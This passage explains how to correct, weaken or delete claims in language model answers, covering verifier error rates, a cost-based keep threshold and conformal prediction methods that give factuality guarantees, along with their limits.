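If a verifier rejects 10% of true claims (a) and accepts 30% of false ones (b), it will score an answer with a true precision of 90% at 84%. The false claims it accepts partly offset the true claims it rejects. A very accurate model makes few false claims, so there is little offset. At a true precision of 99%, the same verifier reports 89%, and nearly all the claims it rejects are true. A measured error rate of 0.6%, like the lowest one in OpenAI's chart, is possible only if the grader rejects almost no true claims, but the grader could still be missing many false ones. People can estimate a and b by labeling a sample of claims by hand, then correct the score, as long as the sample resembles the claims being scored.

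### Correcting, deleting or weakening a claim

For a single answer, the useful output is a list of claims that need attention. The writer can correct a refuted claim if the evidence supplies the right value, for example by changing "1910" to "1911". If the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the writer can keep it with a warning, make it vaguer or delete it.

A simple rule for deciding whether to keep an uncertain claim compares the two ways of being wrong. Suppose a true claim is worth b to the reader and a false one does harm c. Keeping a claim that has probability p of being true is worthwhile if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

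p > c / (b + c)

If a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the writer should keep only claims that are more than 90% likely to be true. For a film recommendation the threshold might be 50%, and for a drug dose well above 99%. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, though, and a verifier's stated confidence is often poorly calibrated.

Weakening an unconfirmed claim often keeps more information than deleting it, as Goren and colleagues found, but both can create new problems. Removing an unconfirmed exception from "Patients pay for prescriptions, except in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland" leaves a sentence that is false for much of the UK. Deleting Curie's chemistry prize would leave any later mention of "her second Nobel Prize" unexplained. So the checker has to reread the whole edited answer, and extract and verify any claims the edit introduced.

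The scores from earlier in this section don't help with these choices, because correcting the date of the chemistry prize and replacing it with "the early twentieth century" both give a precision of 100% and an F1 of 0.71 at K = 18.

### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) keep a claim only if the model's confidence in it meets a threshold. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of edited answers should contain no errors. To do this, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past mistakes to bound future ones.

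The method starts with n answers that people have checked claim by claim. A scoring method gives each claim a confidence, for example by sampling several answers and counting how many agree with the claim. For each checked answer, the procedure records r, the highest confidence of any false claim, or zero if the answer has no false claims. Deleting every claim with confidence at or below r would have left only true ones.

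If α is the acceptable share of answers with an error, the procedure sorts the values of r from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. That value becomes the threshold, and the system deletes every claim in a new answer whose confidence is no higher.

Suppose nine checked answers have r values of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and that errors are acceptable in one answer out of five. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth value, 0.7. If the model gives the false date of Curie's chemistry prize a confidence of 0.6, this threshold removes the claim. It also removes any true claim with a confidence of 0.7 or less.

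A new answer also has an r value, though it is unknown. If the answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its r is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of ranking eighth or lower, in which case the threshold removes all the answer's false claims. This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, but poor scores require a higher threshold, which removes more true claims.

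This assumption, called exchangeability, requires the checked answers and the new one to be as alike as if they had all been drawn from the same shuffled pile. A threshold set on biographies carries no guarantee for medical questions, and a new version of the model or a change in what users ask can also break the assumption. The condition is hard to meet for a public chatbot. It is more realistic for a system that answers one kind of question and whose operators keep labelling fresh samples.

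The guarantee is also an average. If four in five questions were about famous people, a system could meet a 90% target by getting 95% of those answers right and only 70% of the answers about obscure people. An empty answer also counts as correct, so readers also need to know what share of claims the system keeps.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems. They report that it could guarantee correctness for 80% to 90% of answers while keeping most of the original output.

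A later paper, *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024), addresses some of these weaknesses. It adapts the procedure to features of the question to reduce the uneven protection across topics. It also weakens the guarantee when a strict one would delete too much, so an answer might come with a guarantee of 75% instead of 90%. Finally, it trains the confidence scores to keep more true claims.

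*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) covers arguments, where deleting one step can leave the next without a basis. Its method graphs the dependencies between claims and keeps a claim only if the claims it relies on are also kept. On mathematical reasoning problems, it reached 90% correctness under this stricter definition while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. A similar graph could prevent a biography from mentioning "her second Nobel Prize" after the claim about her first has been deleted, but dependencies are much harder to identify in ordinary prose than in a proof.

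All these methods treat the human labels as true. If the people who checked the calibration answers missed a quarter of the errors, as specialists did with the planted errors in *DeepFact*, the threshold will be too low, and the guarantee will cover only the kinds of errors those people would catch.
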